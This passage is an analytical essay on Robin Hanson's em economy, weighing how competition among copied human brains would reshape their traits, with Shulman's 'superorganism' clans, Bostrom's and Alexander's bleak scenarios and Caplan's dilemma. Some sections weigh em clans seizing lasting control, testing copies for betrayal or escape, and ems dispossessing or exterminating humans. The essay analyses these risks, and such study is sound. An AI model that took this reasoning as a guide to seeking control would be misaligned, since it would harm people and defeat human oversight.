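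Other considerations suggest that the correlations in the table are too small. Researchers calculated them after adjusting for influences such as education and occupation. An employer choosing ems by their output would not adjust for these, and so would also select whatever traits go with being educated. Most of the questionnaires also have only three or four questions per trait, and crude measurement usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is.

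The sign is uncertain too, because pay is an imperfect guide to output. Alderotti and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may go into caring jobs, which tend to pay less than average. Some may also earn less because they don't press for more, and an employer deciding whom to copy would prefer someone who does the same work and asks for less. *Agreeableness and Its Consequences*, a summary of 142 earlier meta-analyses, found that agreeableness has effects in a desirable direction for 93% of 275 variables, with an average correlation of 0.16. That average includes many variables unrelated to work. But if agreeableness correlated with productivity that strongly, the top 1,000 would be 0.85 standard deviations more agreeable than the rest of us.

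On the other side, *Who Does Well in Life?* found in a national sample of 9,646 American adults that agreeable people earned less, saved less and were less satisfied with their lives. Alderotti and colleagues found that agreeableness is associated with a larger earnings penalty in English-speaking countries, which they attribute to those countries' highly competitive labour markets. An em economy would be more competitive still. But the correlation between agreeableness and earnings seems to depend a lot on the setting. Alderotti and colleagues' estimate of how much the true value varies between studies implies that it would be positive in about one setting in six.

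The evidence leans slightly towards ems becoming less agreeable, but I have little confidence in this. It is clearer that a taste for leisure would become less common, because it makes an em's work more expensive.

Even a well-measured correlation might not apply to the people whom employers would copy. Multiplying it by 5.3 assumes that the two traits are jointly normal, which implies that the relationship seen among ordinary workers stays linear out to the most extreme ones. The surveys contain practically nobody that extreme. A random sample of 9,646 people has about a one in 800 chance of including even one of the 1,000 most productive people in a world of 8 billion. At the extremes, the line could bend in either direction. Perhaps a little ruthlessness helps an average manager but ruins a great one. Vella cites a 2020 study by Collischon, which found that the effects of agreeableness,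 conscientiousness and neuroticism on wages grow towards the top of the wage distribution. If that trend continues, the shifts would be larger than the table shows.

Hanson notes that most real abilities have thicker tails than the normal distribution, which would put the top 1,000 further than 5.3 standard deviations from the mean. The LessWrong essay *why the tails come apart* explains why the most extreme case on one measure is seldom the most extreme on a related one. In the comments, one reader's simulations suggested that the same case ranks highest on both measures more than half the time only if the correlation is above about 0.95. Another reader similarly warned that such results might depend on the type of distribution the simulation assumes.

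### Where choice runs out

Selective copying changes the proportions of existing kinds of mind but cannot produce a new kind. Harris derives a result that goes back to the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher. If copies never differ from their originals, the average number of copies per mind rises each round by the variance in that number divided by its mean. The rise stops when only the most-copied type from the starting population is left.

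Selection therefore slows as the favored type becomes more common. In the example, the tolerant ems with a 10% advantage increase their share by about 2.4 percentage points a round when they make up half of the population, but by less than a tenth of a point when they make up 99%. The 1,000 chosen clans would go through the same process in each line of work, until nearly all contract lawyers, for example, were copies of one or two people.

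Those one or two people would still be human, and nobody could want time off less than the scanned person who wanted it least. That is only slightly reassuring, because living people vary widely. Some hardly ever want to stop working, and some feel very little for anyone else.

Employers have far fewer people to choose from when they want several unusual traits at once. Suppose they want someone who is one in a thousand on each of three unrelated traits, say legal skill, stamina and indifference to being ended as a spur (a short-lived copy). About eight people in a world of 8 billion should qualify. If they add a fourth unrelated trait that is just as rare, the chance that such a person exists is below 1%. An employer who wants that combination will have to create it by changing a mind that comes close.

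### Where new variants come from

Perfect copying would not prevent this, because, as Bostrom argued, ems would still change as they lived. If two copies spend a year working for different clients, an employer can copy whichever one turned out better.

Learning can also change a population without any selection. Lo and Zhao compare the two by letting a lineage learn from its surroundings and pass on the results, which they call Lamarckian evolution. If each round of learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap between present behaviour and the most successful behaviour, more than half of the original gap is gone after seven rounds. Selection took 145 rounds to do as much in the earlier example. Learning also works just as well when nobody starts with the successful behaviour, whereas selection can then do nothing. The model is something of a best case, because it assumes that learning always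 moves towards the behaviour that the environment rewards. But it suggests that, if ordinary people can get used to life among spurs at all, an em workforce would mostly do so long before the one-in-a-million naturals took over.

Employers can speed up learning by running several copies at once, training each one differently and keeping the best. Lo and Zhao call the general process agent-directed evolution, because in their model the minds decide how many variants to try. Suppose a single attempt is equally likely to close any fraction of the gap, from none to all. The best of ten attempts leaves about an eleventh of the gap on average. On a harder problem, where no attempt can close more than a fifth of the gap, the best of ten closes about 18% on average, and further copies hardly help. Since copies are cheap, ems could run such searches on a far larger scale than any human training programme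 has.

All of this depends on someone correctly judging which variant is best. Lo and Zhao show that if the judge has the wrong target, trying more variants only takes the population to the wrong place sooner, even as its measured performance improves. Natural selection can eventually correct the error, because it responds to what actually succeeds, but the correction may be slow. In an em economy, it might be unwelcome anyway. If caring about clients didn't pay, an employer that mistakenly trained its workers to care about them would lose ground to one that didn't.

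Even if engineers find only a few useful tweaks to the emulated brain, those tweaks could also decide which clans win once selection has narrowed the field to near-equals. With the best clan only about 3% ahead of the next, a tweak worth 4% would put the second-best clan in front until its rival adopted the same tweak.

Recombining parts of different minds would widen the range much further, if it is possible. If engineers could move a skill or a habit from one em into another, and could treat a mind as three interchangeable modules, a thousand scanned people would yield a billion combinations. One of these might have the first lawyer's memory, the second one's stamina and the third one's calm about ending. Nobody knows whether human minds can be divided this way. If brains are as tangled as Hanson thinks, most of the combinations would not work.

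Failed experiments would do little lasting damage, however, because the owner could always go back to the saved original. In Harris's model, a self-designing population can get steadily worse at reproducing itself, since nothing guarantees that a successor improves on its designer. This can't happen if there is an upper limit on how successful any design can be and every design has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy that only ever reproduces itself exactly. Nearly the whole population then ends up close to the highest level of success that any chain of modifications can reach. An em's saved file is roughly a locked copy, though Harris gives each design a fixed level of success, whereas an em's pay depends on who else is competing.

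Harris then considers how valuable such a population is to humans. If that value changes smoothly with success and has upper and lower limits, its average settles at the value typical of the most successful designs, however good or bad the original designs were. If the same holds for ems, a population that started with kind people would stay kind only if that start kept unkind designs out of reach, or if the most successful designs happened to be kind.

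## Loyalty and self-sacrifice among copies of one person

An em that competes alone loses ground when kindness makes it more expensive to employ. But copies of one person can compete as a team, and a good team member needs different traits from a good employee. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that the most successful teams would be superorganisms, his term for groups of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In his Oxford seminar that year, he compared them to social insects such as ants.

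### What a clan gains from members who accept their own end

The simplest gain, which spurs also rely on, is that a worker reloaded from a saved state never gets tired. In Shulman's version, a clan could save one of its members every few minutes, measure that member's work, and load a copy from the sharpest moment for every short job. If a job takes longer than the peak lasts, a copy can read the case file first, and the clan can then save it again and divide the work among copies of the second save. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour, which is roughly what Hanson expects of spurs.

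That gain comes only once. Shulman expected more from training, because its gains accumulate. A clan can try different training on thousands or millions of copies and use the best one as the template for the next generation. It could also edit the software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most of those edits would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so the clan has to be able to delete the failed copies. In an invented example, using peak copies triples a clan's output and each round of training raises it by 2%. After 56 rounds, training has contributed more than the peak copies did, and it can continue. Some methods will depend on the quirks of one brain and be useless to rivals, so a clan that starts early may be hard to catch.

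The clan also has to recover its training costs. Hanson and one of his readers disagreed about whether it could stop its members from undercutting it. Shulman argued that members who share the clan's goals would not try. He doubted that patents and copyright could prevent undercutting, because em labour would be a much larger share of business costs than any software is today, which would make piracy more tempting.

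A clan of copies can rely on self-sacrifice only if its members won't run away when they are due to be shut down. The clan can check this in advance by loading a saved copy, offering it a bribe or a chance to escape, and watching what it does. It can repeat the test a thousand times from the same save, each time on effectively the same recruit. Hanson expects ems to agree to occasional tests that they can't tell from reality, and thinks an em in a strange situation would behave especially loyally because it would suspect a test.

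Even if a thousand copies all pass a test, the clan can be only about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% would betray it in that kind of situation. Shulman imagined billions of copies of one saved state staffing an army, a civil service and a police force, and a billion copies could still include nearly three million traitors. The clan could run many more tests, but only of situations somebody had thought of. A bribe nobody had tried might work on nearly every copy, because they are all the same person.

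### Who would agree to it

Copying somebody does not make them devoted to their copies. Each copy of a selfish person would also be selfish and would like to be the one who keeps running. Shulman's argument therefore depends on there being some people whose beliefs or values already let them accept deletion.

One such belief is about what counts as survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, perhaps regardless of what causes them to continue. Someone who agrees might mind being deleted no more than forgetting a party, as Hanson guessed. Others might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway. Shulman's example is a soldier who would die for her country, and who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

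The PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which Shulman cites, gives some idea of how common the first view is. In 2009, about 36% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that a traveller survives a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter, while 31% thought the traveller dies. In the 2020 survey, the figures were 36% and 34% in comparable departments, and 35% and 40% in a broader international group. In the same survey, 27.5% thought a person would survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation, and 54% thought the person would die.

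The teletransporter is an imperfect analogy for a spur's deletion, because the traveller loses no memories, whereas no one keeps the memories of a spur's last hour. Shulman pointed out that the question concerns a person's future self, not their "copy-siblings". A philosopher might therefore willingly use the teletransporter and still dread being deleted as a spur. On the other hand, some who answered "death" might accept death for a cause, as a soldier does.

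The forecast depends on how rare willing people are, so even a rough figure is useful. If 27.5% of people would accept life as a spur, and willingness is unrelated to productivity, the 1,000 most productive of them would average about 5.1 standard deviations above the mean. The 1,000 most productive people overall would average 5.3, a difference employers would hardly notice. If only one person in a million were willing, employers would have 8,000 candidates, and the best 1,000 would average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. The survey doesn't show what people would do if the deletion were real, but it does suggest that willing people are much more common than one in a million.

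People who care only about their own future also have a reason to make their copies loyal. Suppose Anna is about to split into two copies, and she cares equally about both because both will be her future selves. She would rather they cared equally about each other than have either cheat the other, so she would agree to training that makes them loyal. The copies might not choose this loyalty for themselves after the split, but by then they will already have it.

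### Why selection favours devotion within a clan

Biologists have a simple test for when evolution favours helping others at one's own expense, which they call Hamilton's rule after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. As *The inclusive fitness controversy* states it, a trait spreads through natural selection if and only if

*rb* − *c* > 0.

Here *c* is what the helper loses in reproduction, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so selection favours helping a full sibling only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses.

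Copies have an *r* of 1, so the benefit of a sacrifice only has to exceed its cost. Suppose a tired em could earn enough to keep itself running, but a fresh copy on the same hardware would earn enough to run two. If the tired em accepts deletion, the clan loses one member and gains two, so selection favours the sacrifice. Between ordinary siblings, the same sacrifice would be exactly on the borderline.

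The same logic explains why most cells in our bodies never reproduce outside them. *Multicellularity in animals* explains that selection favours any trait that increases the reproduction of a clonal group as a whole, because its members carry identical genes. According to *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, the first such groups apparently had no conflict to overcome, because they were so small that mutations were negligibly rare. *The Meaning of Death* describes a similar case in single-celled parasites. When one clone causes the whole infection, selection favours altruism whenever it helps the recipient more than it harms the altruist.

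The rule predicts which traits spread, but an em may not feel any of the devotion that selection would favour. Human feelings evolved among people who were almost never clones, so the members of a new clan of copies might start out about as loyal to each other as identical twins are. The clan would become more devoted only if its more loyal versions left more copies, or if somebody trained it.

Relatedness also doesn't have to come from kinship. In the rule's general form, it includes any association between having a trait and receiving help from others who have it. Biologists call a trait a "greenbeard" if its bearers can recognise and favour one another. Ems might do this better than animals because they could let one another inspect their software. Loyalty could then extend to ems who are not kin but share the same commitment, though still not to ems who lack it.

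For everyone else, the rule promises nothing. One common definition, which *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* sets out, measures relatedness against the population average:

*R* = (*Q* − *Q̄*) / (1 − *Q̄*)

*Q* is the probability that the helper and the recipient carry the same version of the gene for the behaviour, and *Q̄* is the same probability for two random members of the population. If we treat clan membership as the gene, and there are 1,000 clans of equal size, *Q̄* is 0.001. An em's relatedness is then 1 to its own copies and about −0.001 to anybody else. Effects on outsiders would have almost no influence on selection, and any sacrifice for them would put the clan at a disadvantage.

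Nearly all biological humans would be outsiders to the clans. The main exceptions would be the people whose scans founded the successful clans, and Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain. The ems would still remember their old friends and love their children, but a clan only 3% more productive than its nearest rival could not give a tenth of its pay to its founder's grandchildren for long.

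### What resets preserve

A clan can test what its members value, but their values can still drift afterwards. Shulman proposes that members agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the same saved mind. No copy then runs long enough to change much, so the clan can have as many workers with the same motives as it likes.

Most animals do something similar by starting each generation from a single cell. Mutations gradually make a body's cells less alike, which can let uncooperative cells spread, and the single-cell stage makes the new body nearly uniform again. The importance of this stage is less clear. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* compared organisms across several independent origins of multicellular life and found that those with a strict single-cell stage had no more cells or cell types than those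 that reproduce by splitting. Clans might likewise stay cooperative without frequent resets.

Resets also conflict with another part of Shulman's plan. A clan gains from training only if it keeps replacing its template with a better one, and each new template has had new experiences. If the clan never updates its template, its values stay fixed, but so do its skills, and its rivals overtake it. If it does update, it has to check each time that the values survived. If the check misses a change in values once in a hundred updates, there is a 63% chance that at least one change gets through over a hundred updates.

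Even a perfect reset protects only the values the clan has when it starts using resets. By then, employers and investors will already have chosen whom to copy, and the clan will have kept whichever versions performed best. Those versions might be kind, but resets would work just as well for a clan that had become ruthless while competing, and nobody could then rely on time or experience to soften it.

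### War, and the danger of a single winner

Governments might try to ban ems of this kind. Shulman thought a ban would be expensive, because countries without one would grow faster. If two economies start out equal and one doubles every four weeks while the other doubles every five, the first will be about six times as large after a year. The country with the ban would have to abandon it or accept being much weaker than its rivals.

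The neighbour might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but the retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. For people who each care about their own survival, this is a disaster, since each faces a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would only have to rebuild the hardware and replace the lost copies. That requires growing tenfold, which takes a little over three months if the economy doubles every month.

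Hamilton's rule gives a similar answer, but only in a world with two clans. If both are the same size, *Q̄* is one half, so relatedness to the other clan is −1. Selection then favours any attack that harms the enemy more than the attacker, including one that loses 90% of the attacking clan to destroy all of the other. With three equal clans, relatedness to an outsider is −0.5 and selection no longer favours the same attack, because much of the benefit goes to the clan that stayed out of the war. Shulman's example is therefore most worrying if the world already has only two powers. Hanson also expects ems to fear the destruction of war, even though they need not fear death.

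Shulman concluded that superorganisms raise the risk of a lasting takeover but reduce the risk that unrestrained competition will strip value out of the population. A group that can fill every post with trusted copies could take control more easily and keep it. It could assign a copy to watch each of the other residents, and use this surveillance to enforce a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent. The same ability would make it easier to form a singleton, which could end the unrestrained competition. He advised choosing, testing and raising the earliest ems with great care, because their values might last.

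### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that maintaining shared values takes a lot of resources and that most of the benefit is available without them. He pointed out the same pattern in evolution, where values are well integrated within a single brain, less so within a family, and much less within a species, and in human organisations, where a team shares more values than a nation. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly. For example, two ambulance crews who both want to save the same patient may block each other's way.

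The pattern is weaker evidence about ems than it looks, because families and nations consist of different minds that nobody can reset. Hanson's more serious objection is that values may be inseparable from the rest of a mind. He thought Shulman was treating them as a small file that a clan could copy into every worker at almost no cost. If an em's values change as it learns its job, someone has to keep finding and correcting the differences, which could be expensive.

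One of Hanson's readers suggested that ems would gain nothing from a shared belief that the individual comes first, but would get the full advantage of shared values if they all put the orders of a particular hierarchy above their own lives, even if they disagreed about everything else. A clan would then have only one commitment to check, though Hanson could answer that this one might be just as tangled up with the rest of the mind.

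He also argued that a clan which keeps returning to one template loses innovation. If one copy spends years on tax law and another on surgery, there may be no way to merge what they learn. The em that does best on average across all tasks may be much worse at each one than a specialist. The clan could keep a separate template for each trade, but the templates' values could then diverge. In an addition to the post, Hanson accepted that all the workers in a given range of tasks would probably be copies of one highly trained em, and that this would help them coordinate a little better. He saw no reason for that to extend to larger scales.

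This objection weakens the case for a loyal economy more than it weakens Shulman's argument about soldiers and officials, because a guard doesn't need to be inventive. Hanson's own book supports Shulman here, predicting that strong central rulers will be more feasible among ems, partly because leaders can put their own spurs in positions of trust.

Hanson also suspected that people are already about as loyal to their teams as they can usefully be, since genes and culture have been adapting us to teamwork for a long time. More loyalty might reduce something else, such as mental agility. But the members of those teams were not clones, so selection would not have adapted us to working with colleagues whose relatedness to us is 1. A clan might be able to become more loyal while losing very little.

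Hanson's main alternative to such devotion is property, contracts and trade. Farmers have long been productive without any devotion to a collective because they would starve if their land yielded too little. An em can also agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, including what the copy will own and that its life will end when it can no longer pay. Ems need property rights anyway to protect them from other clans, so applying the same rights among copies would cost little more. Selection would still favour ems who accept such terms peacefully, but Hanson thought this would demand much less of them than devotion to a superorganism.

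Contracts could support almost everything in Shulman's account of peak copies and much of the training. They don't need to change how an em feels about being deleted, because whoever controls the hardware can delete it regardless. In Shulman's version, successful ems would have to stop minding their own deletion, while in Hanson's they could mind it a good deal and be deleted anyway. Hanson's version preserves more of their human psychology but may be worse for them.

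It is less clear that contracts would prevent superorganisms from winning. Hanson argued that contracts achieve most of the gain, but the remainder could still decide which of two nearly equal clans takes the market, as a useful tweak could. Neither he nor Shulman estimated that remainder or showed that it is positive. Shulman's claim that superorganisms would overwhelmingly dominate an unregulated market therefore goes further than his evidence.

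Devotion could still cause trouble on a smaller scale. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than we trust our families, and more than identical twins trust each other, and he expects clan nepotism to be a worse problem than family nepotism is for us. For example, an expert witness in a surgeon's negligence case might be a copy of the surgeon, so Hanson thinks ems would rely less on expert witnesses. He concludes that ems would need strong policies to suppress nepotism. Outsiders would then depend more on those rules for fair treatment than on the ems' good nature.

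## Whether leisure, love and consciousness would survive because they are useful

Competition would do little harm to the human traits we value if those traits made ems better workers. Employers would then copy people who joke, daydream and fall in love, just as they would copy people who are good at contract law. Hanson thinks many of these traits would be useful enough to survive, at least at first. Bostrom doubted this in 2004, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who reviewed Hanson's book, thinks employers would remove most such traits as soon as they learned how.

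### Bostrom's two scenarios

In a scenario that Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to split an em's mind into modules and to connect one em's modules to another's. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and the standard spreads. An em then has little reason to know arithmetic when it can rent an arithmetic module whenever it does its accounts. It could also rent a module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one that reads its goals and runs its life. Some ems would rather do all this themselves, as some people like to grow their own vegetables. But this would cost them more, and ems that rent modules would gradually replace them.

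The pressure to replace whole ems with partial minds could be strong. To use invented figures, if a whole em costs $5 an hour to run and drafting a contract uses a fifth of its brain, a module that did only the drafting would cost $1 an hour. Hanson calculated that the best clan of lawyers would be about 3% more productive than the next. If so, no clan that kept its lawyers whole could offset a fivefold difference in cost by being better at law.

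An em that rents an arithmetic module stays conscious, but Bostrom worries that a long series of such steps, each sensible for the em that takes it, could end in a rich and intricate society where nobody feels anything. He compares its members to multinational companies and states, which do complicated things but which most people assume have no feelings beyond those of the people in them. Closing a company matters only because of those people, and this society would have no such people. Bostrom does not mind machines replacing biological humans, as long as the machines are conscious.

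Chalmers's argument that an upload would be conscious applies only if the brain's organisation stays the same. Outsourcing mental functions to rented modules deliberately changes that organisation, so the argument doesn't show that consciousness would survive it. Someone could be sure that a faithful em is conscious and still have no idea whether a network of rented modules is.

Bostrom accepts that the most efficient grouping of abilities might be about the size of a human mind. For example, a mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it. But he sees no good reason to be confident of this, because human minds developed in brains that could not copy their own parts or exchange signals at high speed with parts of other brains.

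His other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", requires much less engineering. The workers stay conscious but stop doing things people enjoy for their own sake, such as joking, dancing, playing games, raising children and talking to friends. Perhaps the most successful ems would do nothing but intense, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Employers could get part of the way there by copying people who care about little except work, and the rest of the way by editing the copies.

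### Why play and art paid in the past

If poetry and parties are useless, it may seem odd that evolution produced creatures who like them. Part of Bostrom's answer is that our desires suit an environment that no longer exists. Somebody who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks or egg banks at every opportunity, but hardly anyone wants to. For our ancestors, a desire for sex and a fondness for children were enough to keep them reproducing. If technology stood still, Bostrom expects that evolution would catch up, perhaps by giving people an instinctive dislike of birth control. But this lag doesn't explain play and art, because our Pleistocene ancestors already had those.

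He explains these as costly signalling. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry an extravagant tail, so a peahen who prefers such tails gets a healthy mate. In the same way, a good dancer shows stamina and a generous host shows wealth, and neither is easy to fake. Dancing and parties would have been useful because they showed other people something that those people could not check directly.

Copied minds would have less need of extravagant displays. Many displays in nature exist to win mates, and ems can reproduce without one. Ems could also prove their qualities more easily. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches, and Bostrom thinks that auditors might one day inspect a mind directly. An employer could run a saved copy of an em through a trial week or look up how thousands of its copies had performed. In Alexander's comic example, an em who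 wants to ask a singer out first checks how often her copies have said yes to his, and finds that they did 87.35% of the time.

The survival of some displays would be little comfort. Bostrom mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest, where rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth. Em clans might compete similarly by burning computing time, which would make nobody happier.

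These are good reasons not to rely on signalling, but a trait can be useful in other ways. Children learn by playing, tired people recover by resting, and friends help each other when things go wrong. Whether ems would keep such habits depends on how much the habits improve their work.

### The mood that owners would choose

The same question arises about happiness. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns against judging how an em feels by imagining ourselves in its place. Owners could adjust an em's mood with the software equivalent of drugs or surgery, so we could infer little about its feelings from its working conditions. Owners who wanted the highest return would choose whichever mood was most productive.

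The human record is mildly encouraging. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, which suggests that moderate happiness was useful to our ancestors and might be useful to ems. But Bostrom suspects that cheerfulness may itself have been a way of looking healthy and well liked. If so, people are more cheerful than their work requires, and an owner could gain by making ems less cheerful. Perhaps happy workers waste effort on flights of fancy, and most jobs go best with an anxious determination to avoid mistakes. Bostrom asks readers to imagine running up a steep treadmill, with the next break, which will also be their death, 49 years away. If people instead work best when they are joyful and eager, the em economy could be close to paradise. Bostrom doesn't claim to know which is true.

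The little evidence we have suggests that competition would favour happier minds. Neurotic people earn slightly less than others, and Hanson found that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical labour. But the correlation with earnings is tiny, and both findings concern moods that people already have. Nobody has compared these with moods that evolution never produced but an engineer could.

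### An economy with no human purpose

Hanson says in *The Age of Em* that ems may accept tweaks that suppress sexual desire, because sex takes time and attention and they don't need it to reproduce. Alexander replied that he could do this today with a high enough dose of Paxil, an antidepressant. He expects ems to do it about ten minutes after the em era begins.

He then considers stimulants such as Adderall, which help people concentrate. Their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. An em has no body to damage, an engineer could apply the drug's effect only to the parts of the brain where it helps, and the owner could reload a backup if something went wrong. Employers would therefore have no reason to let a worker's mind drift. Alexander recalls a song about an em who drafts contracts and starts to wonder about philosophy. He says its employer could raise the dose instead of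 deleting it.

Alexander worries most about wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. Surgeons could do this to a living person, and for an em (an emulated human brain) it would take a line of code. An em that controlled its own switch would not need leisure. If its employer held the switch, Alexander thinks the em would be worse off than a slave, because it might never want to think about anything except its task. Most people would refuse such a change, but that wouldn't matter if employers could copy the few who agreed.

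Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother who uses one of the cars wants to drive her child to soccer practice. Then the company finds it more profitable to replace the workers with robots and the inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Banks replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other factories. Once every company has done the same, the economy could still grow, build spaceships and conquer other worlds, but it would benefit nobody. Alexander calls this an "Ascended Economy". He credits the idea to the writer Nick Land, and he developed it further in *Ascended Economy?* after many readers questioned it.

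Alexander places the em world partway between our economy and that one. If employers used all the available tweaks, he would see almost no interesting difference between the em world and that economy. He had already argued in a 2014 post on Slate Star Codex that fierce competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other necessarily eliminates everything that is not as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. There he quotes Bostrom's name for the extreme case, "a Disneyland with no children".

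The battery story removes, one after another, everybody who wants something. Hanson's forecast leaves some of them in place, since biological humans would own much of the capital and could still buy yachts, but their spending might be a small part of the economy. When a reader of Caplan's review asked what all the ems would produce, and why, Hanson answered in the comments that a subsistence economy mostly makes what its members need to subsist. For ems, that means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. Most of the em economy would therefore exist to keep itself running. The same was true of many farming villages, and we don't call them pointless, because the people who ate the food had lives of their own. An em economy would likewise have as much purpose as its workers' lives gave it.

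### Hanson's case for human quirks

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Alexander has too little respect for how well human minds work. Breaks make people more productive, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. People who let their minds wander lose time on the immediate task, but they can find problems and opportunities that nobody was looking for. People who focus only on their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help to form and maintain. Habits like these spread because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expects that repairing and repurposing them will make more sense than discarding them and starting again.

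*The Age of Em* gives its most precise numbers for breaks. It cites research in which mental performance falls by about 0.1% for every minute of work and recovers by about 1% for every minute of rest. After an hour, a worker is about 6% less productive and needs a six-minute break to recover. But an employer who uses spurs can save those six minutes by loading a rested copy. Breaks are therefore among the easiest habits for spurs to do without, even though they have the best evidence behind them. Only ems whose work depends on remembering the previous hour would still need breaks.

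If daydreams produce valuable ideas, a clan could also limit them to one copy in a hundred and give the other ninety-nine stimulants. Love is harder to delegate, because a copy's friendships exist only in that copy's memory. But clan members who already trust each other completely have less need of affection to hold their team together. So Hanson's examples give good reason to think that an em economy would keep some workers who rest, daydream and fall in love, but much less reason to think that a typical hour of em life would include any of these things.

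Hanson limits his claim to the early em era, and his case for that period is good. Engineers would have only a few crude edits, and stimulants have mental as well as physical side effects. Alexander replies that engineers will learn to target one part of the brain at a time. Until they do, it would be hard to improve on an unmodified person who already loves the work.

Alexander has the better case for the later period. Cheap copies would speed up the search for useful edits, and the researchers could be ems. At a thousand times human speed, they would do about 83 years of research in a calendar month. Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* finds the economic argument fairly robust whatever the sociological details, and suggests that the age Hanson describes may soon evolve into something far more radical. The possibilities he mentions include Bostrom's scenarios, in which whatever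 gives humanity its value disappears. He adds that we have no good tools for analysing such outcomes, since mainstream economics studies the economy we have.

The later period would also contain most of the lives. If the number of ems doubles every month, about half of all em experience up to any date occurs in the preceding month. If the ems of the first year kept their jokes and friendships and those of the second year lost them, then by the end of the second year only about one part in 4,000 of all em experience would have come from ems that had them.

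### Caplan's dilemma

Bryan Caplan agrees with Alexander that ems would lose most of their human personality, and he welcomes it. In a ten-point summary on Econlib, he argues that if employers copy robot-like people, ems will hardly differ from other AI, and it is silly to discuss their love lives or religion. Biological humans would then remain in charge of politics and business. But if ems are psychologically like us, he thinks they will "probably do terrible things" to the first biological humans they meet. They would vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth while contributing nothing to production. Within a few of their own generations, ems would also have a separate identity and separate friends, which Caplan considers the preconditions for group conflict, perhaps even genocide.

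Hanson doesn't deny the danger. After the two men debated publicly in October 2016, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%. That is still in the same range as Caplan's illustrative 40% chance per year that ems would seize human property.

If ems keep human psychology, the danger to biological humans comes from that psychology. An em that, out of loyalty to its friends and resentment of idle landlords, helped those friends to dispossess us would still be recognisably human. Keeping ems human and keeping biological humans safe are both ways for human values to survive, but doing more of one could mean achieving less of the other.

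Caplan (2016) thinks docile ems are far more likely, because a docile slave is more profitable than a defiant one. The owner doesn't have to spend anything on frightening it. He also expects people to feel little sympathy for ems and to treat them much like video game characters. In another post, Caplan (2016) adds that an owner could threaten a few dozen copies of an em with death to find out how much they can do, set quotas accordingly, and enforce them with torture.

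In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson looked for evidence that employers or slave owners valued docility. He found nothing about it in data on slave prices in the American South, where buyers paid more for men, for people with artisan skills, and for a guarantee that the slave was not sick or likely to run away. But paying for that guarantee looks rather like paying for docility. He also reports that passive people tend to be more neurotic, more agreeable and less open to new ideas, and that only agreeableness suggests higher productivity in most jobs. Agreeable people earn slightly less, however, which casts doubt even on that. The economist Bradley Hansen objected in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that some statements in this quick review were wrong and others were open to dispute. Neither Hanson nor Caplan has strong evidence about how much docility is worth.

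Even if Caplan is right about docility, humans might not stay in charge, because a docile worker obeys its employer, and the employer may not be human. Peter McCluskey pointed out in a comment on Caplan's post that an owner who checks on the business once a day would leave an ordinary em unsupervised for three or four of its own years. The top em managers would do something like millennia of work between checks. A firm that waited for human decisions would lose to one that let its em managers decide for themselves. McCluskey expects those managers to feel for their em staff, as human managers do, but is less sure that they would feel for humans. Both halves of Caplan's dilemma could then happen at once, with a few managers who kept their personalities and ambition in charge of a mass of obedient workers who had lost their personalities.

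Caplan calls his scenario a great outcome because he doesn't believe that ems would be conscious. He says they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. If he is wrong, his scenario, in which torture motivates trillions of workers, would be among the worst things that could happen. One of his readers asked which part of the brain you would have to leave out to get a perfect substitute for a human mind that isn't conscious, and he doesn't answer this in his posts. Given Chalmers's opposing argument, it would be reckless to build such an economy on the assumption that nobody in it can suffer.

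### Productive work and good lives

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson was surprised that the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan agreed with Alexander that competition tends towards hell unless something like strong moral feeling holds it back. Hanson thought the core of the dispute was whether docile, single-minded workers produce the most. That would be easy to test on ems. An employer could run a hundred copies of one saved mind with their daydreams and friendships and a hundred without, and compare their output after a year. The answer might vary by job and change as the editing improved, but Hanson and Alexander could in principle agree on it.

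Hanson and Alexander would still disagree about what makes a life good. Hanson accuses Alexander of seeing no value in people who are focused on their work. He finds this ironic, because Alexander writes long, careful essays on top of a demanding job as a psychiatrist. Hanson says most of the people we celebrate are workaholics, so we should be able to see value in ems like them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only leisure matters, but Alexander's complaint was about workers who can't think of anything except their task, and his essays were not part of his job. If he were an em, a hospital that paid his running costs and wanted only psychiatry from him would save money by removing his urge to write them.

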